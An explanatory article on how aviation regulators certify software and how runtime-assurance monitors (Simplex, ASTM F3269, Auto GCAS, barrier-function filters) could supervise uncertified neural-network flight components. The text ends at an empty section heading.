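# Can a certified monitor supervise an AI component in flight? Runtime assurance, pilot confirmation and the evidence for each

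## How aircraft software is certified and why learned software does not fit

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote down. Engineers would like to use neural networks in aircraft for tasks such as finding a runway in a camera image or avoiding other traffic. The authorities cannot fully approve these networks by the methods they use for other flight software, so something has to check a network's output before it reaches the controls. If a network proposes a left turn to avoid nearby aircraft, for example, a conventional program simple enough to certify could block the turn if it is dangerous, or a pilot could accept or refuse it. Whether either arrangement is good enough depends on what the authorities require of the software already on board.

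### How the severity of a failure sets the standard

Approval begins with a functional hazard assessment, before anyone examines code. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one stopped or misbehaved. They grade each failure by the severity of its effects, and each grade has a limit on how often such a failure may happen. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the national regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the grades and limits for large aeroplanes in the United States. The last column below adds the design assurance level (DAL) that normally goes with each grade. A DAL determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check a part.

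| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate, per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly thinner safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly thinner margins, much more work, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | B |
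| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |

The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing an overall accident target among possible failures, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains. The target is less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flight hours. The FAA treats these numbers as guidelines and generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Designers were adding backups and cross-checks because of this rule long before neural networks were proposed for aircraft.

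A failure rate makes sense for a pump or a wire because such parts wear out and engineers can count how often. Software does not wear out. A fault in the code is there from the first day and causes an error whenever the right input arrives. For this reason, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, safety assessors do not put a number on software's reliability. Instead, according to EASA, the authorities accept that the risk of a harmful leftover error is low enough if the developer follows a recognised method throughout. The developer of a Level A program therefore demonstrates that the program came out of a very demanding process, not that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

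### What ARP4754 and DO-178C ask for

Two documents describe most of that process. ARP4754, a guideline from the engineering society SAE, covers whole aircraft and their systems. Under it, developers write down what each function must do, check that those requirements are correct and complete, divide them among systems and then among individual pieces of hardware and software, give each piece a DAL, and verify the result. A companion document, ARP4761, covers the safety analyses. This process matters, according to the FAA's circular, because an advisory working group worried in 1998 that techniques suited to simple systems would miss errors in highly integrated ones, where an error may lie in a requirement or in the way two systems interact.

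DO-178C covers the software itself. The FAA recognises it in an advisory circular, *AC 20-115D*, and EASA has a matching text. DO-178C sets out objectives, activities that can meet them, and the evidence that shows they have been met. In plain terms, it makes three demands.

Everything the software does must start as a written requirement. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, and trace the code back to its requirement. The trade article *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* calls this bi-directional traceability. Code with no requirement behind it must be explained or removed. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. This is structural coverage analysis, and it measures the tests more than the program. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for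 DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), it either shows that the requirements-based tests are adequate or supplies the data for improving them.

The required test coverage depends on the DAL. For example, software might sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement, so one test that triggers the warning is enough. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, which adds a test with no warning. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. MC/DC alone is not enough at Level A because, as the test-tool vendor LDRA points out, compilers can add instructions that the source code does not contain.

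DO-178C leaves unstated much of the reason these practices should make an aircraft safe, and an FAA research report had to reconstruct the argument from what the document contains or implies. Much of the practical confidence in them comes from their record, but that record is of conventional software. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center, credits decades of such practice with an extraordinarily safe air transport system.

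### Where a neural network breaks the process

A network consists of many small units, each of which combines its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an optimisation procedure changes the weights until the outputs fit the examples. An engineer can then read every weight but cannot tell which requirement it serves, because the only explanation for its value is that training produced it. Engineers can still write requirements for the whole system, such as "detect the runway from three miles out", but they can trace them only as far as the network, not to the weights inside it.

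The problem often starts earlier, with the requirement itself. Conventional assurance needs what Goodloe calls an actionable specification, which states what must be true when a program finishes if a given condition held before it ran. A tester can then tell a right output from a wrong one. Goodloe's example of a task without such a specification is identifying birds in photographs. Even with gigabytes of labelled pictures, nobody can define a hummingbird in terms of pixels. A runway in haze is hard to specify for much the same reason.

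Code coverage is also a poor test of a neural network. The code that runs a network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions with few branches, so a handful of inputs can execute all of it. Coverage would be about the same if the weights were random and the network useless. Researchers have proposed choosing test inputs until every neuron has been active instead, but Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and "not very meaningful".

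Mathematical proof offers partial help. One property that tools can check is local robustness. For a network N, a known input x₀ and a small distance δ, it requires that

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀),

or in words, that any input close enough to x₀ gets the same answer as x₀. Goodloe reports that such proofs work well on small networks and that scaling them up remains a problem. And the property concerns consistency only. A network that mistakes a taxiway for a runway, and does so for every similar image, satisfies it perfectly.

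These obstacles do not rule out every learned component. Engineers have built collision-avoidance systems by conventional means for years, so they can specify what a safe output looks like, and Goodloe recommends starting with problems of that kind. EASA is developing "learning assurance", which relies on evidence about the training data and the network's performance on unseen data. But EASA (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, warned that the behaviour of such systems may be difficult to describe fully by breaking requirements down.

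### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

If the process cannot supply the evidence, the obvious fallback is to test the network for long enough to measure its failure rate directly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long that would take. They treated the program as a black box that receives K inputs per hour and gets each one wrong with a small probability p. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is then

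P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

A program that always gives the same output for the same input can still appear to fail at random, because its inputs arrive at random. If μ is the mean time to failure and n copies run in parallel, with a fresh copy replacing any that fails, the expected time to see r failures is μr/n.

Butler and Finelli assumed a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which makes the mean time to failure, μ, about 10 billion hours. One copy of the software would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies tested together would take about 114 years to produce a failure. The target for airliners is one in a billion per hour, which allows ten times the failure rate and reduces these times to about 114,000 years and 11 years. A single failure would also be weak evidence of the true rate. To claim the airliner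 target with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would need about three billion hours without any failure (since e⁻³ is about 0.05), and would have to start the test again if the network were retrained.

Fixing faults during testing and extrapolating the improvement does not get around the problem either. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. On that trend, the last fault that had to be removed would still take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Across the six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

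Simulation is a stronger objection today than it was when they wrote. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would simulate a billion flight hours in about six weeks. But they would measure the failure rate in the simulator's world. A failure rate as low as one in a billion depends on rare cases, and the result would miss any that the simulator leaves out or makes too rare.

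Other specialists differ on how much statistics can establish about software reliability. Littlewood, of City University in London, concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case and worth doing where possible, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

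All of this applies to ordinary software as much as to neural networks, but the approval of ordinary software has never depended on measured failure rates. Much of the evidence used instead is unavailable for a network, so its approval has to rely on testing, which falls well short of demonstrating the most demanding failure rates. Testing is more practical for a failure classed as major, which has a limit of one in 100,000 hours. About 300,000 failure-free hours would support that claim at 95 per cent confidence, and a hundred copies could log those hours in roughly four months. This suggests designing the aircraft so that a wrong output from the network cannot by itself cause anything worse than a major failure. EASA currently excludes learned components from the two highest assurance levels.

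### How much authority the AI has

A DAL reflects how much harm a failure could do. EASA uses a separate scale to describe how the AI and the human divide decisions and actions. In the table, the examples for Levels 1B to 3A follow EASA's, and those for 1A and 3B were added for illustration.

| EASA AI level | What the AI does | Human authority | Example in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | A display marks other aircraft found in a camera image |
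| 1B | Helps the human choose an action | Full | The system suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot confirms or changes |
| 2A | Acts automatically while the human can check every decision | Full | The system continues an automatic landing unless the pilot goes around |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, and shares tasks with the human | Partial | A virtual co-pilot works with a reduced crew |
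| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human stepping in after an alert | Limited | An operator overseeing a fleet of drones ends one drone's flight |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no human involved | None | A drone flies its whole mission unsupervised |

EASA's 2026 conference paper also lists a Level 0, for AI that processes information with no direct user and no link to a decision, such as a network that sorts recorded sensor data. The 2024 concept paper gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2, but EASA (2026) has since published a proposed new issue that extends to Level 3.

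The level and the DAL can vary independently. A Level 1A display that shows the runway in the wrong place in fog could contribute to a crash, even though the pilot makes every decision. The level also depends only on human authority, so a network that flies with nobody overseeing it is at Level 3B whether or not a certified program checks each of its commands.

### Seconds to act, or minutes

How well a program or a pilot can check an AI component's output depends heavily on the task. A collision avoidance system issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, and newer designs such as ACAS Xu can also call for turns. A monitoring program has something definite to check, because a computer can calculate from positions and speeds how close the aircraft will pass. However, a pilot has hardly any time to check the advisory. Two airliners flying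 head-on at 450 knots each close a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so from five nautical miles apart they have twenty seconds.

AI decision support, such as advising a crew where to divert with a sick passenger, leaves the crew minutes to think. A program can confirm that the fuel will last and the runway is long enough, but it is much harder for it to weigh a worsening forecast at one airport against a better hospital near another, and two competent crews might well choose differently. Low decision rates make testing easier in principle. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that receives one input a day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, needs only about 1.3 years of testing to reach their target. But somebody must also judge whether each answer was right, which is the difficult part for a diversion.

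Either a certified monitor or a pilot could sit between the AI and the controls. The monitor would watch the AI in flight and hand control to a trusted backup when necessary, an approach known as runtime assurance. The pilot would have to confirm what the AI proposes before the aircraft acts on it.

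## The parts of a runtime-assurance system

Runtime assurance grew out of work on ordinary control software, where engineers needed a way to try a new controller on a working machine without wrecking the machine if the controller was faulty. In 1998 a group that included the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed the Simplex architecture for this purpose. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace today's aviation standard to that proposal and to a 2001 paper in which Sha applied it to aerospace.

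A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. The module gives control to the simple controller when the complex one's commands could lead to danger. It can also switch back once the system is safe and stable (*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, 2025). One early prototype balanced an upright rod on a moving cart. Developers could load untested control software while the system ran, because the simple controller took over whenever the rod left the range in which it was stable (Crenshaw, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, 2008).

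### Why the backup is simple

The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides, gives the reasoning. It models the chance that a program runs for a time t without failing as

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Suppose a team writes three versions of a program and lets them vote, which leaves a third of the budget for each. If one version with the whole budget would complete 90 per cent of its missions, each of the three would complete about 73 per cent, and a two-out-of-three vote would be right in only 82 per cent. The lecture concludes that this kind of redundancy does not pay. That depends on the starting point, however. In the same model, voting wins once the single version fails in fewer than about 4 per cent of missions, provided the three versions fail independently. A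 backup that does less avoids the trade-off, because a program with low complexity can be reliable on a small budget.

The lecture illustrates this with Joe, a student who must write a program to sort a list. He is certain to get a slow method right and has an even chance with a fast one. A wrong answer fails the exercise. Joe's best plan is to run the fast method, check the result, and use the slow method if the check fails. This works because checking that a list is complete and in order is much easier than sorting it.

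An aircraft cannot return to the state it was in before a bad command, so the system has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the aircraft safe. The states in which the backup can do this form the recoverable set. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the edge of that set as the switching condition in Simplex.

### The Boeing 777 and a closer example

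Jackson and colleagues cite the Boeing 777 as an airliner that already works this way. They say it runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, a chapter written from inside Boeing, describes a different arrangement and mentions no 747-based controller. The same flight computers calculate the commands in both the Normal and the Secondary mode. They change to Secondary when equipment fails, for example when they lose all air data, and not because the aircraft is approaching a dangerous state. Secondary mode also lacks the protections against leaving the normal flight envelope. A failure or a pilot's switch activates the third mode, Direct, which bypasses the flight computers. The 777 is therefore a poor example of a monitor that checks the behaviour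 of an uncertified component, though it is a good example of a complex system with simpler backups.

The ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and returns control when the flight path is clear of terrain. The recovery is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) uses this kind of system as its first worked example. In that example, the unassured function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

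### The five parts

A committee at the standards organisation ASTM wrote F3269-21 for drones but notes that parts of it may suit crewed aircraft. The document divides a runtime-assurance system into five parts. Four of them must be "assured", meaning that there is enough evidence that they were developed rigorously.

| Part | What it does | Assured? |
|---|---|---|
| AI component (in the standard, the "complex function") | Produces the command that the aircraft normally follows | No |
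| Input manager | Checks data before the other assured parts use it | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Chooses which command the aircraft should follow | Yes |
| RTA switch | Passes on the chosen command and no other | Yes |
| Recovery function | Produces a safe alternative command | Yes |

The unassured part can be a neural network, a commercial product whose source code is unavailable, or a person. A person can also serve as the recovery function.

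### One control cycle

Suppose a neural network flies a survey drone that must stay above 400 feet. The engineers set the monitor to take over at 500 feet, and the system repeats its cycle ten times a second.

The cycle starts with the sensors. The altimeter reads 505 feet, and other instruments show a descent of 30 feet per second. The input manager first removes or marks values that are impossible in themselves, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. It then checks independent measurements against the way an aircraft can move. A drop from 800 to 505 feet in a tenth of a second would mean a descent of nearly 3,000 feet per second, so the input manager would reject it. It labels the data it passes on with qualities such as accuracy and delay.

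Meanwhile the network, using its own inputs, commands a further descent. A monitor may check the AI's command, the command leaving the switch, the aircraft's behaviour, or any combination of these. If it checks the AI's command, that command must also pass through the input manager. The drone's monitor checks only altitude. Since 505 feet is above the threshold, it selects the network, and the switch passes the network's command to the controls.

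Two cycles later the drone is at 499 feet. The monitor selects the recovery function, and the switch passes on its command to climb, which ASTM requires to be available at the moment of selection. If sensing and switching take half a second, and the drone can then reduce its descent by 8 feet per second every second, it still loses another 71 feet before leveling off at about 428. If it were descending at 45 feet per second, it would lose about 149 feet and break the limit. For this reason the standard requires designers to work out every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

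The monitor may return control to the network once the drone is above 500 feet and the network is behaving acceptably. If the network keeps commanding a descent, the recovery function stays in control. If the drone goes below 400 feet, the runtime-assurance system has failed. Designers should prevent rapid switching between the network and the recovery function, and set the threshold so that unneeded interventions stay within an agreed rate.

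Some designs use a filter instead of a switch. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* explains that a filter changes an unsafe command gradually rather than replacing it at once.

### Where the system may operate

The designers must also establish where the protection works. ASTM defines the coverage of a system with several recovery functions (RF) and monitors (M) as

D = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …).

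Each set on the right contains the operating conditions in which engineers have shown that one recovery function or one monitor works. The aircraft may use the AI component only in D, where at least one of each is available. Taken literally, the formula could allow a point where the only monitor detects terrain and the only recovery function avoids traffic. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, describe the condition more strictly, saying that the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable recovery function.

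### Assurance levels and the 2021 revision

The more severe an unprotected AI failure would be, the more rigorously engineers must develop the other parts. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if the AI component performs a function that calls for Level A, the parts that keep it within bounds must meet Level A too. The standard sets no such level for the AI component. Runtime assurance therefore moves the most demanding work to software that engineers can verify, but this doesn't determine how much regulators then relax their demands on the AI.

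The recovery function can be the hardest of these parts to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the function is safe. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s, and the architecture prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The checks still need full assurance because the system's safety depends on them.

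The title of the first edition of F3269, published in 2017, covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft, while the 2021 title covers the behaviour of aircraft systems generally. The revision added more worked examples and an arrangement of several monitors with an arbitrator to settle conflicts between them. It was also meant to let developers upgrade the AI component after certification with as little re-approval as possible. This matters for neural networks because every retraining effectively produces a new program. ASTM's catalogue still listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026, with no later one.

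One of the new examples, from a software specialist at the FAA, is a machine-learning autopilot that continues to learn in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the runtime-assurance system intervenes. The pilot is a second backup and can disengage the autopilot or take the controls directly. The example appears in a non-mandatory appendix and illustrates how a designer could combine a monitor with a pilot, but it is not evidence that the pilot would react in time.

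### What certifying the monitor involves

A certified monitor has to go through the DO-178C process, which a neural network cannot complete. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* (2024) works through the case of a detect-and-avoid system, which locates other aircraft and determines how to keep clear of them. Torens, Nagarajan and their colleagues on the paper came from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the CISPA research centre for information security and the air-taxi maker Volocopter.

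Such a system relies heavily on ADS-B, a radio signal that each aircraft uses to broadcast its position. The signal is precise, but an attacker can fake it, so the monitor compares it with a second sensor. The two must agree to within, for example, a quarter of a nautical mile in distance and 200 feet in altitude, and the monitor must repeat the check every ten seconds. Depending on the result, the monitor may block certain warnings or allow only horizontal manoeuvres.

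F3269-21 requires a separate recovery function, but the design does not have one. Torens and colleagues argue that it does not need one because the system only adds to a pilot's awareness in good visibility, so switching it off is safe. This argument would not work for a network that is flying the aircraft, since something else would have to take over.

Engineers first write a rule, such as the ten-second rule, in plain English and number it. They then write it as a formula in RTLola, a language for specifying monitors. The formula for the ten-second rule counts the ADS-B validity reports from the last ten seconds and raises an alarm if there are none. A compiler translates the formula into program code and copies the rule's number into it, so that a reviewer can trace the rule from the English text to the code. The RTLola tools also calculate how much memory the monitor needs and check that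 no calculation depends on its own result.

Torens and colleagues explain how this method would help to meet sixteen DO-178C objectives, which do not include structural coverage. Six of them rely on the compiler translating correctly, but the team left formal qualification of the compiler and certification of the switching logic to later work. Until someone qualifies the compiler, engineers must review and test its output like any other code.

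The published example also contains the kind of errors that such a review has to catch. One rule limits the error in the bearing to another aircraft, but the printed formula reverses it, so the alarm sounds when the error is within the limit and does not sound when the error is too large. In the sample of generated code, missing brackets change how that error is calculated. These may be mistakes in preparing the figures rather than faults in a working monitor. But a reviewer could trace the reversed rule through every step from the English sentence to the code and still have a monitor that does the opposite of what the sentence requires. The formula is, however, short enough for a person to find the mistake by reading it.

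### The argument for supervision

The case for letting a certified monitor supervise an uncertified AI component has five premises:

1. Engineers can write down the unsafe condition.
2. The monitor can observe that condition using trustworthy data.
3. The monitor can act in time.
4. A safe recovery exists.
5. The monitor and the AI do not fail together.

If all five are true, the AI component cannot cause the unsafe condition, whatever it commands. If any is false, a dangerous command can get through, because the argument includes no other protection. F3269-21 requires defined limits, checked data, known delays and a recovery function, but none of its numbered requirements directly requires the monitor and the AI to fail independently.

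A minimum altitude is easy to specify, but it is hard to define what makes a diversion airport a poor choice. The monitor also protects only against conditions its developers anticipated, which Crenshaw describes as a general limit of Simplex. The drone's altitude monitor, for example, would not stop the network from flying into a thunderstorm.

A monitor can use a well-defined condition only if it can detect it. Crenshaw points out that a faulty sensor could have toppled the rod in the early prototype, however good the trusted controller was. Detection is harder when it depends on interpreting a scene. Jackson and colleagues, writing about self-driving cars, argue that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, should step in only when necessary, and should catch the dangerous cases. They doubt that a conventional monitor can meet all three requirements. In snow, for example, a laser scanner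 picks up reflections from the flakes. A monitor that reacts to a few reflections will brake on an empty road, but one that ignores them may miss a motorcycle. Software that can distinguish snow from a motorcycle may be too complex to verify. Jackson and colleagues propose instead that the main controller select sensor readings that prove the road is clear, and that the monitor check only that proof.

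To meet the timing premise, the monitor must look ahead. Crenshaw gives the example of a car three metres from a wall and moving towards it at three metres per second. The car is safe now but will hit the wall in one second, and a monitor that waits until the car is unsafe will act too late.

A timely warning is useful only if the system also has something safe to switch to. According to Crenshaw, Simplex works only where engineers can separate the minimum safe behaviour from the features they would like to have. In her laboratory, model cars stopped when their positions were uncertain. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its recovery function has to keep it flying.

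The last premise concerns causes of failure that the network and the monitor share. If a faulty altimeter feeds both, each may register 600 feet when the drone is at 300. The drone could then descend through its limit even if the monitor's software had no errors.

The five premises together don't guarantee that the AI does its job well. The network could survey the wrong field at 600 feet without the monitor intervening. It could also command so many descents that the recovery function does most of the flying, and ASTM would still count the operation as safe. ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed AI component. Poor performance can also become a safety problem, because an aircraft that keeps recovering safely from failed landings will eventually run out of fuel.

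## When the monitor must take over, and what it hands control to

The survey drone's monitor took over at 500 feet, however fast the drone was descending. That was high enough at 30 feet per second but not at 45, because a drone descending faster loses more height before it levels off. A boundary that works at any speed must account for the aircraft's whole state, including its position, speed and attitude, and for what the recovery function can do from that state.

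### Within limits but past saving

An aircraft can be within all its limits when an accident is already unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* therefore distinguishes allowed states, which meet every limit at this moment, from a safe set, a group of allowed states that the aircraft never leaves while a particular controller is flying it.

The recoverable set is the largest safe set that the recovery function can offer. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set R that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

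s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R.

Here s is the aircraft's state, β(s) is the command that the recovery function gives in that state, and f gives the state one time step later. If the recovery function takes over anywhere in R, the aircraft stays in R from then on. A different controller might save the aircraft from states outside R. For example, an aircraft in a canyon may be able to escape by turning, but if its recovery function can only climb and the walls are too high to clear, the state is not recoverable.

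The switching rule follows from this definition. The monitor lets the AI component act only if every state the aircraft could reach before the next check is still in R. If the aircraft starts in R, either the AI's command keeps it there until the next check, or the monitor rejects the command and the recovery function keeps it there. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the aircraft never leaves R. This holds whatever the AI commands, provided the predictions are right.

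Phan and colleagues list three ways to apply the rule. If the aircraft's response is predictable enough, the monitor can simulate the AI's command for one time step. If wind or other disturbances matter, it can calculate all the states that might result. Or the designers can shrink R by the furthest any command could move the aircraft in one step, and have the monitor hand over control as soon as the aircraft leaves the smaller region.

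Each method needs some description of R. Engineers can calculate it on the ground and store it, which leaves little work for the flight computer. However, the calculation becomes intractable for systems with many variables, and the methods that still work tend to find a set much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the flight computer can simulate the recovery during the flight, starting from the state that the AI's command would lead to. If the simulated path stays within limits and ends in a state known to be safe, the command can go ahead. This handles changing surroundings better, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

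### The height needed to pull out of a dive

Suppose an aircraft is sinking at v metres per second. The system takes t seconds to detect the danger and start the recovery, which then accelerates the aircraft upwards at a metres per second squared. The aircraft loses vt metres during the delay and v²/(2a) metres while the descent slows to zero, so it needs

height = vt + v²/(2a).

For a sink rate of 100 m/s, a delay of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 40 m/s², this is 50 + 125 = 175 metres. A 5-g pull-up provides roughly that acceleration after subtracting gravity. Each extra second of delay adds 100 metres. Doubling the sink rate to 200 m/s raises the total to 600 metres, because the first term doubles and the second quadruples. Phan and colleagues use the same second term for the braking distance of a small ground rover approaching an obstacle.

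The formula assumes the acceleration points straight up, which is reasonable in a shallow dive. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s in a 30-degree dive also sinks at 100 m/s, but if it pulls up along a circular arc, it loses 134 metres after the delay instead of 125. In a vertical dive, the second term would be only half the true loss after the delay.

Even in a shallow dive, 175 metres is too low for the switch, because the AI can increase the sink rate between checks. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the AI can increase the sink rate by 20 m/s every second. By the next check, the aircraft could have lost 10 metres and be sinking at 102 m/s, and recovery from there needs 181 metres. The monitor must therefore take over at about 191 metres, unless it can tell from the AI's command that the sink rate will not increase.

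### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) makes this kind of prediction in flight. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) reports that the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. When that path touches the terrain plus a safety buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

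In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings and his instructor's radio calls had no effect. Auto GCAS then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The average sink rate during the fall was more than 270 m/s, for which the formula above gives a pull-out height of over a kilometre.

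The designers ranked the system's aims as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Putting collision prevention last proved critical in getting pilots to accept the system. Many of the requirements follow from the first two aims. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, when its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or when equipment the system relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one, or turn the system off.

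To find out what pilots would regard as interference, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much time was left before it would have been too late to clear the ground. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left. At a sink rate of 100 m/s, an aircraft descends 150 metres in that time. An alert pilot will normally have pulled up before the system intervenes.

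#### The record in service

Research on the idea began in 1984, according to Air Force Materiel Command. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, reports that 103 test flights, ending in 2010, included 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014 and had installed it on more than 600 by 2016. The student over Arizona was the fourth pilot it saved.

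Later counts differ slightly. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the count. The F-35 received the technology in 2019. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

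These saves are strong evidence that an automatic takeover can work in time, but they do not give a success rate, because they leave out cases where the system should have acted and did not. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Air Force Materiel Command gave the same figure as a goal before the system entered service, so it is probably an engineering estimate and not a measured result. The flight tests were extensive, but 1,670 consecutive successes rule out only failure rates above about one in 560, at 95 per cent confidence.

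#### A human instead of a neural network

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, as Hobbs and Li point out, and it supervises a human. Its record therefore supports the premises about timing and recovery, but not the whole case for supervising an AI. The pull-up works the same way whether a human or an AI put the aircraft into the dive. But the margin that keeps the system from interfering comes from the habits of human pilots. A neural network feels no discomfort near the ground, so unless its training keeps it clear of the boundary, it may trigger the recovery far more often than a pilot would.

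The exceptions also matter more with an AI. A trained pilot seldom flies very slowly with the nose high close to terrain, so a system that does nothing there still prevents most crashes. If the monitor is the only protection against an AI, those states are outside the recoverable set, and the monitor must take over before the aircraft reaches them. Landing is harder because the aircraft has to approach the ground. An AI that lands the aircraft would need a different monitor for that phase, one that can distinguish a good approach from a bad one.

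### Replacing the command or adjusting it

Auto GCAS switches from the pilot's command to its own in one step. A filter instead makes the smallest change that keeps the aircraft safe. At each moment it looks for the command u that minimises

‖u − u_AI‖²,

where u_AI is the AI's command, subject to a safety condition and to what the controls can physically do. The usual safety condition uses a control barrier function, a number h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The condition is

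dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The safety margin may shrink by at most a fraction γ of itself per second. This maximum rate approaches zero as the margin does, so the aircraft can approach the safety limit but not cross it.

In the dive, leaving out the delay, the margin is the height that remains after a full pull-up, h = z − v²/(2a), where z is the height above the ground. A little algebra turns the barrier condition into a minimum upward acceleration:

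u ≥ a(1 − γh/v).

The table applies this to an aircraft sinking at 100 m/s, with a = 40 m/s² and γ = 0.5 per second. At each height, the AI commands an upward acceleration of only 10 m/s².

| Height | Margin h | Command after a filter | Command after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 325 m | 200 m | 10 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 225 m | 100 m | 20 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 165 m | 40 m | 32 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 125 m | 0 m | 40 m/s² | 40 m/s² |

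The filter intervenes earlier and more gently than the switch, which waits until the last moment and then corrects as hard as it can. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* found the same pattern in a simulation of an object accelerating towards an obstacle. Both methods kept the object clear, but the filter was slightly more cautious. Abrupt switching can wear out the controls and alarm passengers, though designers can soften it by blending the two commands near the boundary.

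A filter is harder to build and check because it has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, and its designers must prove that a solution always exists within the limits of the controls. If h were simply the height above the ground, the aircraft could reach a point where no permitted command met the condition. The designers should therefore keep a recovery function for cases where the filter finds no solution. Making the smallest change at each moment can also disrupt the flight more overall, since an early turn can avoid a hard pull-up later.

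A fixed manoeuvre can also be easier for pilots on board to trust. Pilots trusted the roll and pull-up of Auto GCAS partly because it resembled what they had learned to do themselves. The engineers could verify that one manoeuvre in advance, whereas a filter can produce a different response each time.

### The cost of a cautious boundary

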